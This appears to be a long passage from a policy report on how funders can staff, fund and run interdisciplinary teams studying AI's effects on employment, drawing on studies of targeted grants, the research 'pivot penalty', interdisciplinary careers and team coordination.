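Other comparisons found smaller effects or none. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute, compared targeted and open funding in Norway and Switzerland and found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes of topic than open grants. But papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, so the researchers may have done the work they promised while their other research continued much as before.

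In Sweden, calls for proposals may have influenced researchers' choice of topic more than the funding did. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and found that applicants moved towards a call's topic more than similar researchers who had not applied. Rejected applicants moved as far as the winners. Writing a proposal may have drawn applicants into the subject, or they may have applied because they were already moving towards it. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have settled which. If writing a proposal did draw them in, a call on AI and employment could attract more researchers to the subject than it funds.

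These studies measure changes of topic, and a team can change topic without combining disciplines. NSF's ADVANCE programme, which promotes gender equity in science and engineering, is a closer test of whether funding brings disciplines together. Its publications drew on a wider mix of disciplines than comparable disciplinary work, according to an abstract in NSF's public repository. This is consistent with problem-focused funding supporting work across fields, although the programme may also have attracted people who already worked that way.

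*Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact* (Park, Maity and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason not to abandon disciplinary grants. The study linked 350,000 grants from 164 agencies to 1.3 million papers. Interdisciplinary grants tended to produce interdisciplinary papers, but they yielded fewer papers than disciplinary grants, and their interdisciplinary papers had less impact. The highly interdisciplinary papers that did best had support from strongly disciplinary grants, especially several in combination.

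A mixed team would struggle to assemble such a combination in time. If its economist and its computer scientist each applied for a disciplinary grant with a 20.5 per cent chance of success, both would win in the same round only about 4 per cent of the time. A funder could avoid this problem by deciding on two linked grants together, one for the economics and one for the computer science, with a shared date for the result. Park and colleagues also measured impact by citations, which matter less to a ministry than whether the answer is correct and arrives in time.

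### Money for research on AI's effects

Several funders now reserve money for AI and society, but their terms exclude much of the research this report covers. Humanity AI (2026), a group of ten American foundations including Ford and MacArthur, plans to spend $500 million over five years. In September 2026 it announced a $10 million call on education, work, and the arts and humanities, with a deadline six weeks later.

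Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, paid at the start where feasible, which would help a new team to hire. But the lead organisation must be an American non-profit, people affected by AI must direct the work, and projects that are primarily research are not eligible. A university team that wanted only to measure junior hiring would not qualify, but a trade union that wanted the figures to negotiate over trainee posts might qualify with the university as its partner.

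AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, supports individual researchers at various career stages and brings them together in an interdisciplinary community. In November 2025 it announced awards worth $18 million. An economist could use an award to learn how to test AI agents. But because AI2050 chooses researchers separately, they would have to organise themselves into a team with a shared question and a deadline.

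The UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants come closest to a dedicated call for AI-impact research. They support work on the risks that arise when AI spreads through society, such as deepfakes or failures in finance and health care. The institute opened its first round in October 2024 with £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each. Applicants had about six weeks to apply, and the institute planned to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025, three and a half months after the call opened. That is much slower than Fast Grants but quick enough for a one-year project to finish within about 16 months of the call. At that pace, a call that opened in January 2027 would produce final results in spring 2028, after the EU's rules on hiring software take effect, so the funder would have to ask for a first result within six months.

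### A panel and a budget for a new discipline

A discipline of AI-impact research could eventually have its own reviewers and a regular share of a research council's money. Bammer similarly wants interdisciplinary researchers to organise, agree on standards and form their own body of reviewers, because otherwise outsiders will go on judging their work. She has been developing a discipline for research on complex problems, called Integration and Implementation Sciences.

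Applicants might gain if AI and employment became a single field on the official list. An unchanged proposal that now scores 1 for interdisciplinary distance would score 0, and on the curve fitted to the Australian data, its chance of success would rise from 14.7 to 20.5 per cent. That is the largest gain these figures support, and applicants would get it only if the new field also brought better-matched reviewers. Recognition is also slow. Australia and New Zealand published the list in 2008 and didn't replace it until 2020.

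Training reviewers would take even longer. After finding academic posts, most of the first graduates of a new doctoral programme would need several more years of experience before they could judge large grants. A funder could form a panel sooner with senior economists, sociologists and computer scientists, but it can already do that for a dedicated call.

A regular budget would be more useful for slow questions, such as how people become experts when AI does beginners' work, because researchers could plan beyond the next call. Kolarz and colleagues suggest that UKRI consider a permanent emergency programme that could launch several calls a year. A funder could give AI-impact research a similar standing budget without creating a discipline, and appoint a new panel for each problem. A discipline's permanent panel would have more experience of the subject, but its members might also favour proposals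 that resemble their own research, as Oxley's panellists did.

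## Staffing the work: researchers who change field and researchers who span fields

A funder staffing a mixed team can hire specialists to apply their skills to AI, or it can look for people who already work in several fields. Both choices carry a risk. Researchers who move a long way from their earlier work tend to write less influential papers, and young researchers whose work spans many fields tend to stop publishing sooner.

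### The pivot penalty

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work, a move they call a pivot. For each author of a paper, they counted how often the reference list cited each journal, and compared these counts with the counts for the author's papers from the previous three years. The score is

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

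Here a is the list of counts for the new paper and b is the list for the earlier ones. The dot product a · b is the sum, across all journals, of the product of the two counts. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a, and |b| is the same for b. An author who cites the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and one who cites none of the earlier journals scores 1.

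Suppose each subject has only one journal, and a labour economist has only ever cited the economics journal. If the economist's next paper cites economics and computing equally, its pivot score is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. If it cites computing nine times for every citation of economics, the score is 1 − 1/√82, or about 0.89.

Hill and colleagues applied this measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. Papers with large pivots were also harder to publish. Almost all the preprints with the smallest pivots were later published, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest were published within five years.

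The relationship was negative in 143 of the 153 fields with enough papers to test. The three largest exceptions were branches of computing, where the measure works less well because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences and the database treats each year's proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who tests AI agents can therefore appear to have changed subject just by citing this year's conferences instead of last year's.

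### Whether the move causes the fall

Less successful researchers may pivot more often, which would make pivoting look harmful even if it weren't. In Hill and colleagues' sample from 2005 to 2010, a full pivot from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall of 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a hit. When they compared papers by the same author, the fall was 4.1 points, so differences between authors account for a little under half of the raw gap.

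Some of the remaining penalty may arise because readers in a new field don't know the author's reputation. When the comparison was limited to the same author's papers in the same journal, the penalty shrank to 3.1 points, but most of it remained.

Retractions provided a test closer to an experiment. When a journal withdraws a paper, other researchers who had built on it have a reason to move that doesn't come from their own ability or ambition. Hill and colleagues compared 18,505 researchers who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction, but had not written it, with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's pivots grew by 0.037 more than the comparison group's, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points more. In the larger group who had cited a retracted paper at least once, the corresponding differences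 were only 0.025 and 0.4 points. The researchers who had relied more on the retracted work moved further and saw a larger fall in their chance of a hit, as one would expect if moving causes the fall.

This is good evidence that pivots can reduce impact, but a poor guide to how much. Dividing 0.7 by 0.037 implies that a full pivot lowers the hit rate by 19 percentage points, which is more than the entire 7.4 per cent hit rate of papers with the smallest pivots. A retraction could also hurt researchers in other ways, for instance by casting doubt on a whole line of research or costing them a grant.

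A smaller test in psychology strengthens that suspicion. It covered 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited findings that later failed to replicate. Their pivots grew by only 0.014, but their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the pivots alone had caused this, a full pivot would lower that chance by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is imprecise, but some of the harm may well have come from the failed replications themselves. The within-author figure of about four points is a safer rough estimate of the penalty.

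### The move into COVID-19 research

The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer comparison than a retraction for a team studying AI and employment, because a call for urgent research draws people into a subject rather than pushing them out of one. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020 and found a median pivot of 0.82, against 0.60 for other research.

Three of their examples illustrate the scale. One researcher had recently written about the statistics of crime, and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the spread of the virus. Another had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines, and scored 0.51 for a paper on a COVID-19 vaccine. A third had already worked on MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and scored 0.18.

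Papers from 2020 had not had time to collect many citations, so Hill and colleagues assigned each one the hit rate of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019. By this measure, COVID-19 papers did better than other papers with pivots of the same size. But the penalty remained, and the expected hit rate fell by 61 per cent from the smallest pivots to the largest. If a topic gave researchers with the smallest pivots a 10 per cent chance of a hit, it would give those with the largest about a 4 per cent chance.

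However, the relationship was negative in only about 60 per cent of fields among COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90 per cent for other papers from the same year. Many fields had few COVID-19 papers, so chance could explain part of the difference.

Research on AI's effects may earn a similar premium while journal editors are eager to publish it. The premium would help the careers of people who join a team, but it would reflect demand for the topic and wouldn't make their estimates more accurate.

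The penalty also doesn't show that the moves were a mistake. It compares papers by their influence among researchers, and a health ministry in 2020 had more use for a forecast of infections than for another paper on crime. A funder of urgent research may accept a less cited paper if the alternative is no answer in time. The funder should worry more that a newcomer will make an error a specialist would have avoided, and citations and journal rankings measure such errors only indirectly.

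### What the penalty means for a mixed team

At first sight, evidence from the pandemic is discouraging for mixed teams, which seem to offer a way to avoid the penalty because each member can stay close to familiar work while the team takes on something new. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, an increase of 28 per cent, and their authors worked with new people unusually often. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors did better on average, but Hill and colleagues found the penalty in both large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and whether or not the authors acknowledged a grant.

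A small example shows what a team's composition can change. Suppose that a study of entry-level jobs has three parts, each leading to a separate paper: an analysis of payroll records, a test of what AI agents can do, and interviews in firms. A team of three labour economists could divide these among themselves, with two of them learning a new method. A mixed team could give each part to a specialist. Hill and colleagues fitted a straight line to papers from 2010:

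chance of a hit = 9.06% − 6.87 percentage points × pivot

The pivots in the table are assumptions, and the chances follow from the line.

| Part of the study | Pivot, three economists | Chance of a hit | Pivot, mixed team | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | 0.3 | 7.0% | 0.3 | 7.0% |
| Tests of AI agents | 0.9 | 2.9% | 0.3 | 7.0% |
| Interviews in firms | 0.7 | 4.3% | 0.3 | 7.0% |
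| Average | 0.63 | 4.7% | 0.3 | 7.0% |

The mixed team's papers are about 50% more likely to be hits than the other team's. Part of that advantage may come from the kind of people who pivot rather than from pivoting itself. Using the within-author figure of 4.1 percentage points for a full pivot, the gap between the teams shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

If the team instead writes one joint paper, Hill and colleagues compare its whole reference list with each author's earlier work and average the results. Suppose that 60 per cent of the references are to economics, 30 per cent to computing and 10 per cent to sociology, again with one journal for each subject. Three economists would have an average pivot of 0.12. An economist, a computer scientist and a sociologist would average 0.51, even if each had done only familiar work.

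The measure therefore cannot distinguish a team that divides its work sensibly from one whose members all lack the relevant expertise. The penalty in large teams is a reason not to assume that more people will make up for a lack of expertise. It is much weaker evidence against a team of specialists who each keep to their own part. However, such a team has to combine the parts, and the hit rates leave out the time that takes.

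### Researchers who span fields from the start

A team could reduce that disadvantage by hiring people who already work across its disciplines, but few of them may still be in research. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed the publishing careers of 154,021 people who received doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They sorted references into 14 broad disciplines and scored each paper by the share that fell outside its main discipline. A paper with 12 of its 30 references outside would score 0.4, about the average. A researcher's initial score was the median for papers published from five years before the doctorate to one year after it.

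Among the 1 per cent of researchers with the highest initial interdisciplinarity scores, half had stopped publishing within about eight years of graduating. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, those between the top tenth and the bottom quarter, half were still publishing after 20 years. The rest of the top tenth also stopped early, as did the bottom quarter, whose early work was the narrowest.

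Berkes and colleagues counted a career as over after five years without a publication. Some of these people may have taken good jobs in companies or government, and some may have chosen a broad thesis because they never wanted an academic career. But most exits came when researchers were looking for faculty posts or approaching tenure, the decision on whether to make their post permanent. That decision can come about eight years after the doctorate for a former postdoc. This timing is consistent with departments turning away people whose work doesn't fit, but doesn't prove it.

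Among the researchers who remained, those who began above the median in interdisciplinarity became less interdisciplinary, especially in the first few years after graduating, while those who began below it quickly became more so. Berkes and colleagues found that this second group was responsible for the overall growth of interdisciplinary research. New researchers were consistently less interdisciplinary than those already working.

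The biomedical figures give some idea of how many interdisciplinary researchers the earlier comparison of British grant holders may have missed because they had already left research. Such people may be treated differently in economics and computer science, though, and computer scientists in particular have good jobs available outside universities.

A short contract on a mixed team can make it harder for early-career staff to find their next post. A new PhD who spends two years on such a team will apply for posts just as departments are deciding whom to keep. If everything from those two years is the team's joint work, an economics or computer science department may find too little of its own field in it. A new PhD could reduce this risk by leading one part of the project, such as the payroll analysis, and publishing it within a single discipline.

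The first graduates of a new discipline would face a longer period of risk. A thesis in AI-impact research would probably draw on economics, computing and sociology, and until the discipline had its own departments, people from older disciplines would decide whether to hire its author. If the graduates fared like the most interdisciplinary biomedical researchers, about five of a first class of ten would still be publishing eight years later, when the discipline would need them to supervise students. Berkes and colleagues also found that more interdisciplinary supervisors tended to have more interdisciplinary students. They warn against assuming that the supervisors caused this, but if they did, the early departures would also slow the training of the next generation.

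A discipline with plenty of posts of its own would remove much of this danger, because its departments would be looking for these graduates. But such posts are hard to create, as cognitive science shows. Until they exist, a doctorate in economics or sociology would be less risky for students.

### Computer scientists who write about society

Many computer scientists already write about the effects of AI without colleagues from other disciplines. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, studied 101,919 technical AI papers posted to a preprint repository between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications. They also trained software on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical or social concerns, and ran it on the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

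Teams that included social scientists or humanists, but no natural scientists, devoted an average of 20.9 per cent of these sentences to such concerns, compared with 7.8 per cent for teams of only computer scientists and engineers. The difference was larger for the paper's main question, which was about society in 35 per cent of papers by the first kind of team and 8 per cent by the second.

Yet the computer scientists' share of all sentences about society rose from 49.0 per cent in 2014 to 71.2 per cent in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent. Markus and colleagues found no significant trend in the proportion of papers written by computer scientists alone, so they attribute the rise to a change in what computer scientists write about. Possible reasons for this change include conferences that require statements on social impact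 and a general shift from basic methods to applications.

The figures don't show that social scientists have stopped studying AI, because the repository holds technical work and a sociologist's article on trainees in law firms would normally appear elsewhere. The classification also misses some interdisciplinary researchers. It counted anyone with at least 90 per cent of their earlier publications in computing as a computer scientist, including someone who had spent years applying computing to social questions.

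A paper can also mention a social problem without reporting any findings about it. It may open with the harm that hate speech does and then describe only a better way to detect it. The software would count the opening, but a ministry would learn nothing from the paper about how much harm AI systems cause. Funders can probably find computer scientists who want to work on social questions fairly easily, and an open invitation might attract many more of them than economists or sociologists. A funding call on entry-level jobs could guard against this imbalance by requiring named people to lead the payroll analysis and the interviews.

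### Whether AI assistants make it easier to change field

Hill and colleagues' data end in 2020, before researchers could ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar method or write the code for it. If AI assistants have made changing fields much easier, the pivot penalty measured in those data may overstate how hard it is to staff a team with newcomers.

Biomedical researchers have moved between fields more since then. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, examined the publications of 775,323 scientists. The share of authors who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 per cent in 2022 to 35.5 per cent in 2025, nearly a quarter above the earlier trend. The average pivot, measured on a somewhat different scale from Hill's, shrank until 2022, then rose from 0.226 to 0.242. The increase was clearest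 among senior authors, while the pivots of junior authors hardly changed.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much each author relied on AI for writing by measuring how closely the text of recent papers resembled language model output. Authors whose papers showed strong signs of AI use worked in more fields and entered new ones more often. They had already done so before ChatGPT appeared, though the gap widened afterwards. People who like to explore may have been quicker to adopt the tools. Zheng and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI caused the moves, and they didn't test the quality of the work in the new fields.

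In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found much less change in research as a whole. They analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics and the health and life sciences, and most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued after 2022 as before. This is compatible with individuals changing field more often. If a biologist takes up engineering and an engineer takes up biology, both have pivoted but the overall mix of topics is the same.

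AI also seems to pull researchers towards subjects that are already well established. James Evans of the University of Chicago and his colleagues reached that conclusion in a January 2026 *Nature* study of 41 million papers, according to FQxI's *Risky Business*. If AI tools work best where there is already a large literature, a team studying a new problem would gain less from them.

The most direct evidence on whether AI can stand in for expertise comes from an experiment at a large British firm. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI would let people do the work of another occupation. The business magazine Fortune (2026) identifies the firm as IG, a financial technology company, and describes three groups of employees. Web analysts regularly wrote articles for the company's website. Marketing specialists did related work but didn't usually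 write such articles, and data scientists and software developers did no work of this kind.

With AI, the outsiders could outline an article about as well as the web analysts. The marketing specialists also matched the analysts at writing the article, but the technology specialists did not. The researchers say people hit a "wall" when a task is too far from what they know. Charter, a publication about work, cautions that the sample was very small and the tasks narrow. Newer AI models have also appeared since the experiment, and they may have changed which tasks outsiders can do.

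If the result carries over to research, AI would help a labour economist plan a test of AI agents and perhaps run a simple one. But the economist might still not notice that the answers were in the agents' training data. An economist who had already worked with computer scientists would be in a better position, much as the marketing specialists were.

People are using AI for tasks outside their own occupations. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites an analysis in which such tasks made up 16.8 per cent of workplace use of ChatGPT. It also describes widespread concern about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks complete but is of low quality. A mixed team has some protection against workslop, because a member who knows the subject can check what another member produces with AI.

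In at least one area, people from other fields have done more than help occasionally. *Deciphering Scientific Collaboration in Biomedical LLM Research* (2025) reports that computer scientists at first wrote almost all the biomedical papers on language models, then shared the work with other disciplines. More recently, researchers from outside computing have led or jointly led much of it. They were applying a new tool to a subject they already knew, which is easier than using the tool to take up a new subject.

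Most AI assistants are also designed for one person at a time. Mirji, Degbotse and colleagues (2026), in *Aïra*, argue that mixed teams need a different kind of assistant, and built a prototype that turns a meeting transcript into a glossary, a list of each discipline's assumptions and a record of disagreements. They tried it with 17 participants in a programme for philosophers and neuroscientists. Some found it helpful for clarifying unfamiliar terms, but the trial tested only whether the system was workable, not whether it improved their research.

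Given this evidence, a funder can reasonably expect newcomers to learn faster than they did in 2020, but has little reason to leave the specialist in AI testing or the labour economist off the team.

### Whom to hire

For a question with a deadline, the safest core team is a group of established specialists whose usual methods already fit part of the problem. The pandemic examples suggest choosing those whose past research is closest to the new question. A labour economist who has studied how computers changed office work resembles the researcher who moved from MERS to COVID-19, while one who has spent a decade on pension reform would have more to learn.

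Ranking applicants by pivot score would be a mistake, although a funder could calculate the score by comparing the references in each proposal with those in the applicant's recent papers. In the 2010 data, pivot size accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether a paper became a hit. A funder would learn more about whether an applicant can do the work by reading two or three of their recent papers.

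Young researchers are not clearly better or worse than older ones at changing subject. When Hill and colleagues compared authors who had published at the same rate, a full pivot reduced the chance of a hit by 5.0 percentage points in the first three years of a career and by 3.1 points after ten years or more, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. In a larger sample that included authors with different publication rates, the penalty grew slightly with experience. Age is therefore a poor reason to choose one person over another. Job security is a better reason, because a tenured economist can publish a paper that few people cite with less risk to their career.

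The team also needs at least one person who can follow the arguments of more than one discipline. Based on the careers that Berkes and colleagues studied, a good choice may be someone with a clear home discipline and some experience outside it, such as an economist who has published a few papers with computer scientists. Such people are more common than those who have always worked across several fields, and they are more likely to have a secure post. A researcher who has always spanned fields may be even better at connecting the rest of the team, but should get a contract that accounts for the greater career risk.

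Unlike a time-limited mixed team, a new discipline would need people willing to leave economics or computer science for good, and to teach students who would never belong to either field. It could recruit senior researchers as its founding staff, since they have less to lose. Promising jobs to its students would be harder, and a university that cannot commit to permanent posts for at least some of them would be asking them to bear most of the risk.

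### A post to return to

A time-limited programme can guarantee its members a return to their departments when it ends. This is a practical incentive because it limits what they can lose by joining. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that *Nature* responded to the study of pivots with an editorial, which argued that a willingness to explore new fields deserves incentives and encouragement. Neither Hill's team nor Berkes's tested guaranteed returns, so the case for them is an inference from the evidence on careers.

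For someone with a permanent post, the guarantee should cover more than the salary. The department should agree in writing how it will treat a report to a ministry when the person next applies for promotion. For a researcher who is not yet tenured, the university could stop the tenure clock, so that time on the programme does not count towards the period before the tenure decision. Otherwise an economist who spends two of six years on a mixed team would have only four years to produce the papers the department expects.

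If an economist leaves for two years, somebody else has to teach their courses, so the programme should also pay the department for a replacement. That replacement will usually be on a fixed-term contract, so the guarantee protects the economist partly by passing the insecurity to a younger colleague. A funder that cares about early-career researchers should count that as a drawback.

Postdoctoral researchers have no permanent post to return to, so such a guarantee does not help the team members who need it most. The programme could instead employ them for a year after the team delivers its answer, with a desk and a mentor in a department of their own discipline. They could use the year to turn their part of the work into papers and apply for jobs. If a £2 million programme had four postdoctoral researchers at £60,000 a year each, the extra year would cost £240,000, or 12 per cent of the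 budget. The funder would have to set that money aside at the start, because a team under pressure to meet a deadline would be tempted to spend it.

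## Running a mixed team to a deadline and closing it

Before a mixed team can produce results, its members have to sign data agreements, hire staff and learn enough about each other's methods to work together. The time this start-up work takes matters little in a ten-year programme, but it could take up most of a one-year programme.

### The start-up lag in tobacco research

One of the few measurements of the lag comes from the Transdisciplinary Tobacco Use Research Centers. The US National Cancer Institute launched them in 1999 because tobacco researchers were retreating into separate disciplines. Each centre had to run at least three main projects, each about as large as one funded by a standard NIH grant. It also had to train researchers, pay for small pilot projects, provide shared technical services and collaborate with the other centres.

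*Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) compared six of these centres with ordinary NIH grants to individual tobacco researchers. The centres ran 39 projects between 1999 and 2009, 33 of them for five years and six for ten. One comparison group was 21 ten-year grants, and the other was 39 grants that matched the centres' projects in length and timing.

| Papers published | Six centres | 21 ten-year grants | 39 matched grants |
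|---|---|---|---|
| In year 2 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| In year 3 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| In total by year 10 | 579 | 359 | 251 |

In their first two years the six centres published only eight papers between them, while the matched grants produced 13. The centres overtook the matched grants in the third year and the ten-year grants by the fifth. The centres' output in their third year was close to that of the ten-year grants in their second, so the centres were roughly a year behind. Slow journals don't explain the gap, because all three groups had to publish in them.

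Hall and colleagues think the centres lost time setting up training programmes, shared services and rules for exchanging data. Earlier research on the centres' first three years found conflicts, unproductive meetings and staff turnover. The centres also had more junior investigators than the other groups.

The centres' later lead is less impressive than the totals suggest, because the totals include papers from pilot projects, shared services and work between centres. The main projects averaged 1.66 papers a year, compared with 1.70 for the ten-year grants and 1.01 for the matched grants. At that rate, the 39 main projects would have produced about 370 papers over their combined 225 years, leaving about 200 from the centres' other activities. The ten-year grants produced almost as many papers as the main projects, over a combined 210 years.

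Both long-running groups had also been through a selection process, since the comparison covered only centres with continuous funding, and reviewers are more likely to renew a grant that has already produced papers. Several members of Hall's team worked for the institute that had paid for the centres.

However, the centres were more reliable than the matched grants. Ten of the 39 matched grants produced no papers, compared with one of the centres' 39 projects. Hall and colleagues suggest that meetings twice a year, a formal review halfway through and visits from the funder kept the projects moving. For a funder that needs one answer by a set date, this reliability is more useful than a high average.

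A team may be able to get through part of the lag before its grant begins. *Integrated clinical research ensembles* describes clinical teams whose publication rates rose almost as soon as they formed. The teams had already defined a problem and written a proposal together to compete for internal funding, which may explain the early rise. But many members already published a lot, so a team of strangers might not do as well.

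*The AGING Initiative experience* describes a less encouraging example, a research network on older people with several chronic illnesses. After three years, the network had 18 papers published or in press, but only two came from the pilot projects it had funded. Another 11 papers were still on their way to publication, ten of them from those projects.

A team with nine months to answer a question does not have time for the tobacco centres' lag. It can leave out the training programme and most of the shared services, and recruit people who have worked together before. It can also report to a ministry without waiting for a journal to publish its findings.

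### The cost of extra universities

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) covers 491 collaborations funded by NSF. Projects with more universities had fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. These projects also did less to coordinate their work, which accounted statistically for their poorer results.

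Cummings and Kiesler found that dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were the practices most strongly associated with good outcomes. Investigators who organise a project well may also be better at the research itself, so the practices may not fully explain the outcomes. A funder can still easily act on the finding by asking who will do each task and when they will explain their results to the others.

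The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes a study of 549 NSF-funded groups in information technology. Larger groups were more productive five to nine years later, but an extra member added less if the group spanned many disciplines or institutions.

Distance causes delays too. In 120 complex software and hardware projects, teams spread across cities or time zones had more trouble with slow replies, requests for clarification and repeated work. The National Research Council also cites research that found the most conflict and the least trust in teams made up of two groups in two places. A team studying entry-level jobs would have this structure if all its economists were at one university and all its computer scientists at another, and it would then be divided by discipline as well as by place. One remedy is for a computer scientist to spend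 the first two months with the economists.

If that isn't possible, the team can divide the work into modules so that most discussion is between people in the same building. The computer scientists could test AI agents at one site while the economists analyse payroll records at the other. Both groups would still need to use the same list of occupations to combine their results.

Much of the advice on running teams comes from studies of businesses and other organisations. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) says that research on science teams is limited and that some practices will not suit every team. It's sensible to choose practices that need little time or money and to check whether they are working.

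### Planning a nine-month study

Suppose a labour ministry will set its training budget in October 2027 and wants to know whether AI agents have reduced junior hiring. A team that starts in January has nine months.

**Defining the decision.** The team and the ministry should write down who will decide, on what date, between which options, and which result would change the choice. For example, the ministry might plan to subsidise trainee posts if junior hiring has fallen at least 10 per cent further in occupations that use agents heavily than in other occupations. If it would subsidise the posts whatever the team found, it doesn't need the study by October.

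Without such an agreement, a question about junior hiring can easily grow into a study of the future of work. Two early warning signs are that team members give different answers when asked what the ministry will do with their estimate, and that no official has agreed to receive it.

**The team should draw on only a few disciplines.** Each should supply something the decision requires. The team must reconcile the methods of every pair of disciplines, and going from three disciplines to six raises the number of pairs from three to 15. For this study, labour economics, computer science and sociology are probably enough, and the team can consult a lawyer about data without making law a fourth part of the research.

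The number of people also matters. Ten people who each give a tenth of their time supply the same hours as two who each give half, but they form 45 pairs instead of one. The National Research Council cites evidence that teams do better when members devote a larger share of their time to the project.

A team can also include a discipline in name only. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (Cushing, Little and Osti, 2026) describes AI collaborations in which researchers from the humanities and social sciences "parachute in" to advise on one aspect and have no say over the whole. Computer scientists sometimes complain, in turn, that their partners want them only to build software. The project plan can reveal both problems. For example, if it first lists the sociologist for an ethics review in month six, the others have designed the study without sociology.

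**The team should agree on terms and standards of evidence.** Economists usually use "agent" to mean a person or firm that makes decisions, but computer scientists may mean a piece of software. "Entry-level" is harder to agree on, because an economist with payroll records might count everyone under 25, while a sociologist might count anyone who does beginners' tasks, including a 35-year-old who has changed career. The team should choose one definition before it analyses the data, and record how many people the other definition would add or remove.

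Cushing and colleagues report that humanities and social science researchers complain about partners who borrow their terms without involving them, and about funded projects that leave no time to integrate different views. A kick-off meeting can address some of these problems. A glossary written by an AI assistant may also help, but team members still have to agree on what it says.

They also need to agree on what each method can establish. Payroll comparisons can estimate how far junior hiring fell. Tests of AI agents can show that software can do a task, but not that employers have used it to replace anyone. Interviews can explain why a firm stopped hiring trainees, but interviews at six firms cannot show how common this is. If members question a method only after it gives an unwelcome result, they probably skipped this discussion.

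**Set staged deliverables.** The National Academies recommend a team charter, systematic project management and regular debriefs on what went well and badly. For the junior-hiring study, the timetable could look like this:

| By the end of | The team delivers | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| January | A statement of the decision and a list of agreed definitions | The ministry and the team meet again before any analysis begins |
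| March | Access to payroll records and a trial of AI agents on one occupation | The team switches to published employment statistics, or the funder stops the study |
| June | An interim estimate with a range | The ministry starts to plan with other evidence |
| August | The payroll analysis, agent tests and interviews | The team reports the parts that are ready |
| September | The final report and a complete archive | The ministry uses the interim estimate, with a warning |

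Each part should be useful without all the others. If each of the three has an 80 per cent chance of being ready in August, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three will be ready is only 51 per cent. If the ministry can act with just the payroll analysis and one of the other two parts, the chance that it will have what it needs rises to 77 per cent.

Academic incentives can delay even a well-planned project. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers, most of them at universities, who build AI systems for social problems. One said that a doctoral student might spend months on engineering, with no clear route to a paper, while others published three papers a year. Another had added unnecessary improvements to a method in order to get practical work past reviewers.

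These researchers were building tools for organisations such as charities and hospitals, whereas the junior-hiring team is measuring an effect. But its computer scientist might be similarly tempted to invent a new test of AI agents when an existing one would do. The extra work would show up in the plan as a task that no part of the ministry's decision requires.

The team should **publish interim findings** so that the ministry has something to use if the final report is late, and outsiders have a chance to find mistakes. But if the team reports, say, a 12 per cent fall in June and corrects it to 5 per cent in September, officials who have already announced a subsidy may be reluctant to withdraw it.

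The June report should therefore give a range, a date and the most likely reasons for a revision, and the team should send any correction to everyone who received the first figure. Repeated postponement is a sign of trouble, because a team with no figure it is willing to show in June may not have one in September.

Researchers trained in a discipline of AI-impact research could complete some of these steps faster, because they would already share definitions and standards. They would still have to negotiate access to payroll records and find out what the ministry wanted. A funder can give successive mixed teams part of the same advantage by passing each team's definitions, data agreements and tests on to the next.

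### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a much larger mixed effort with repeated deadlines. Governments asked for it at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UK government commissioned it, and a secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute supports it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

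More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the experts controlled the content. Computer scientists were the largest group among the senior advisers to the first edition. The others included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

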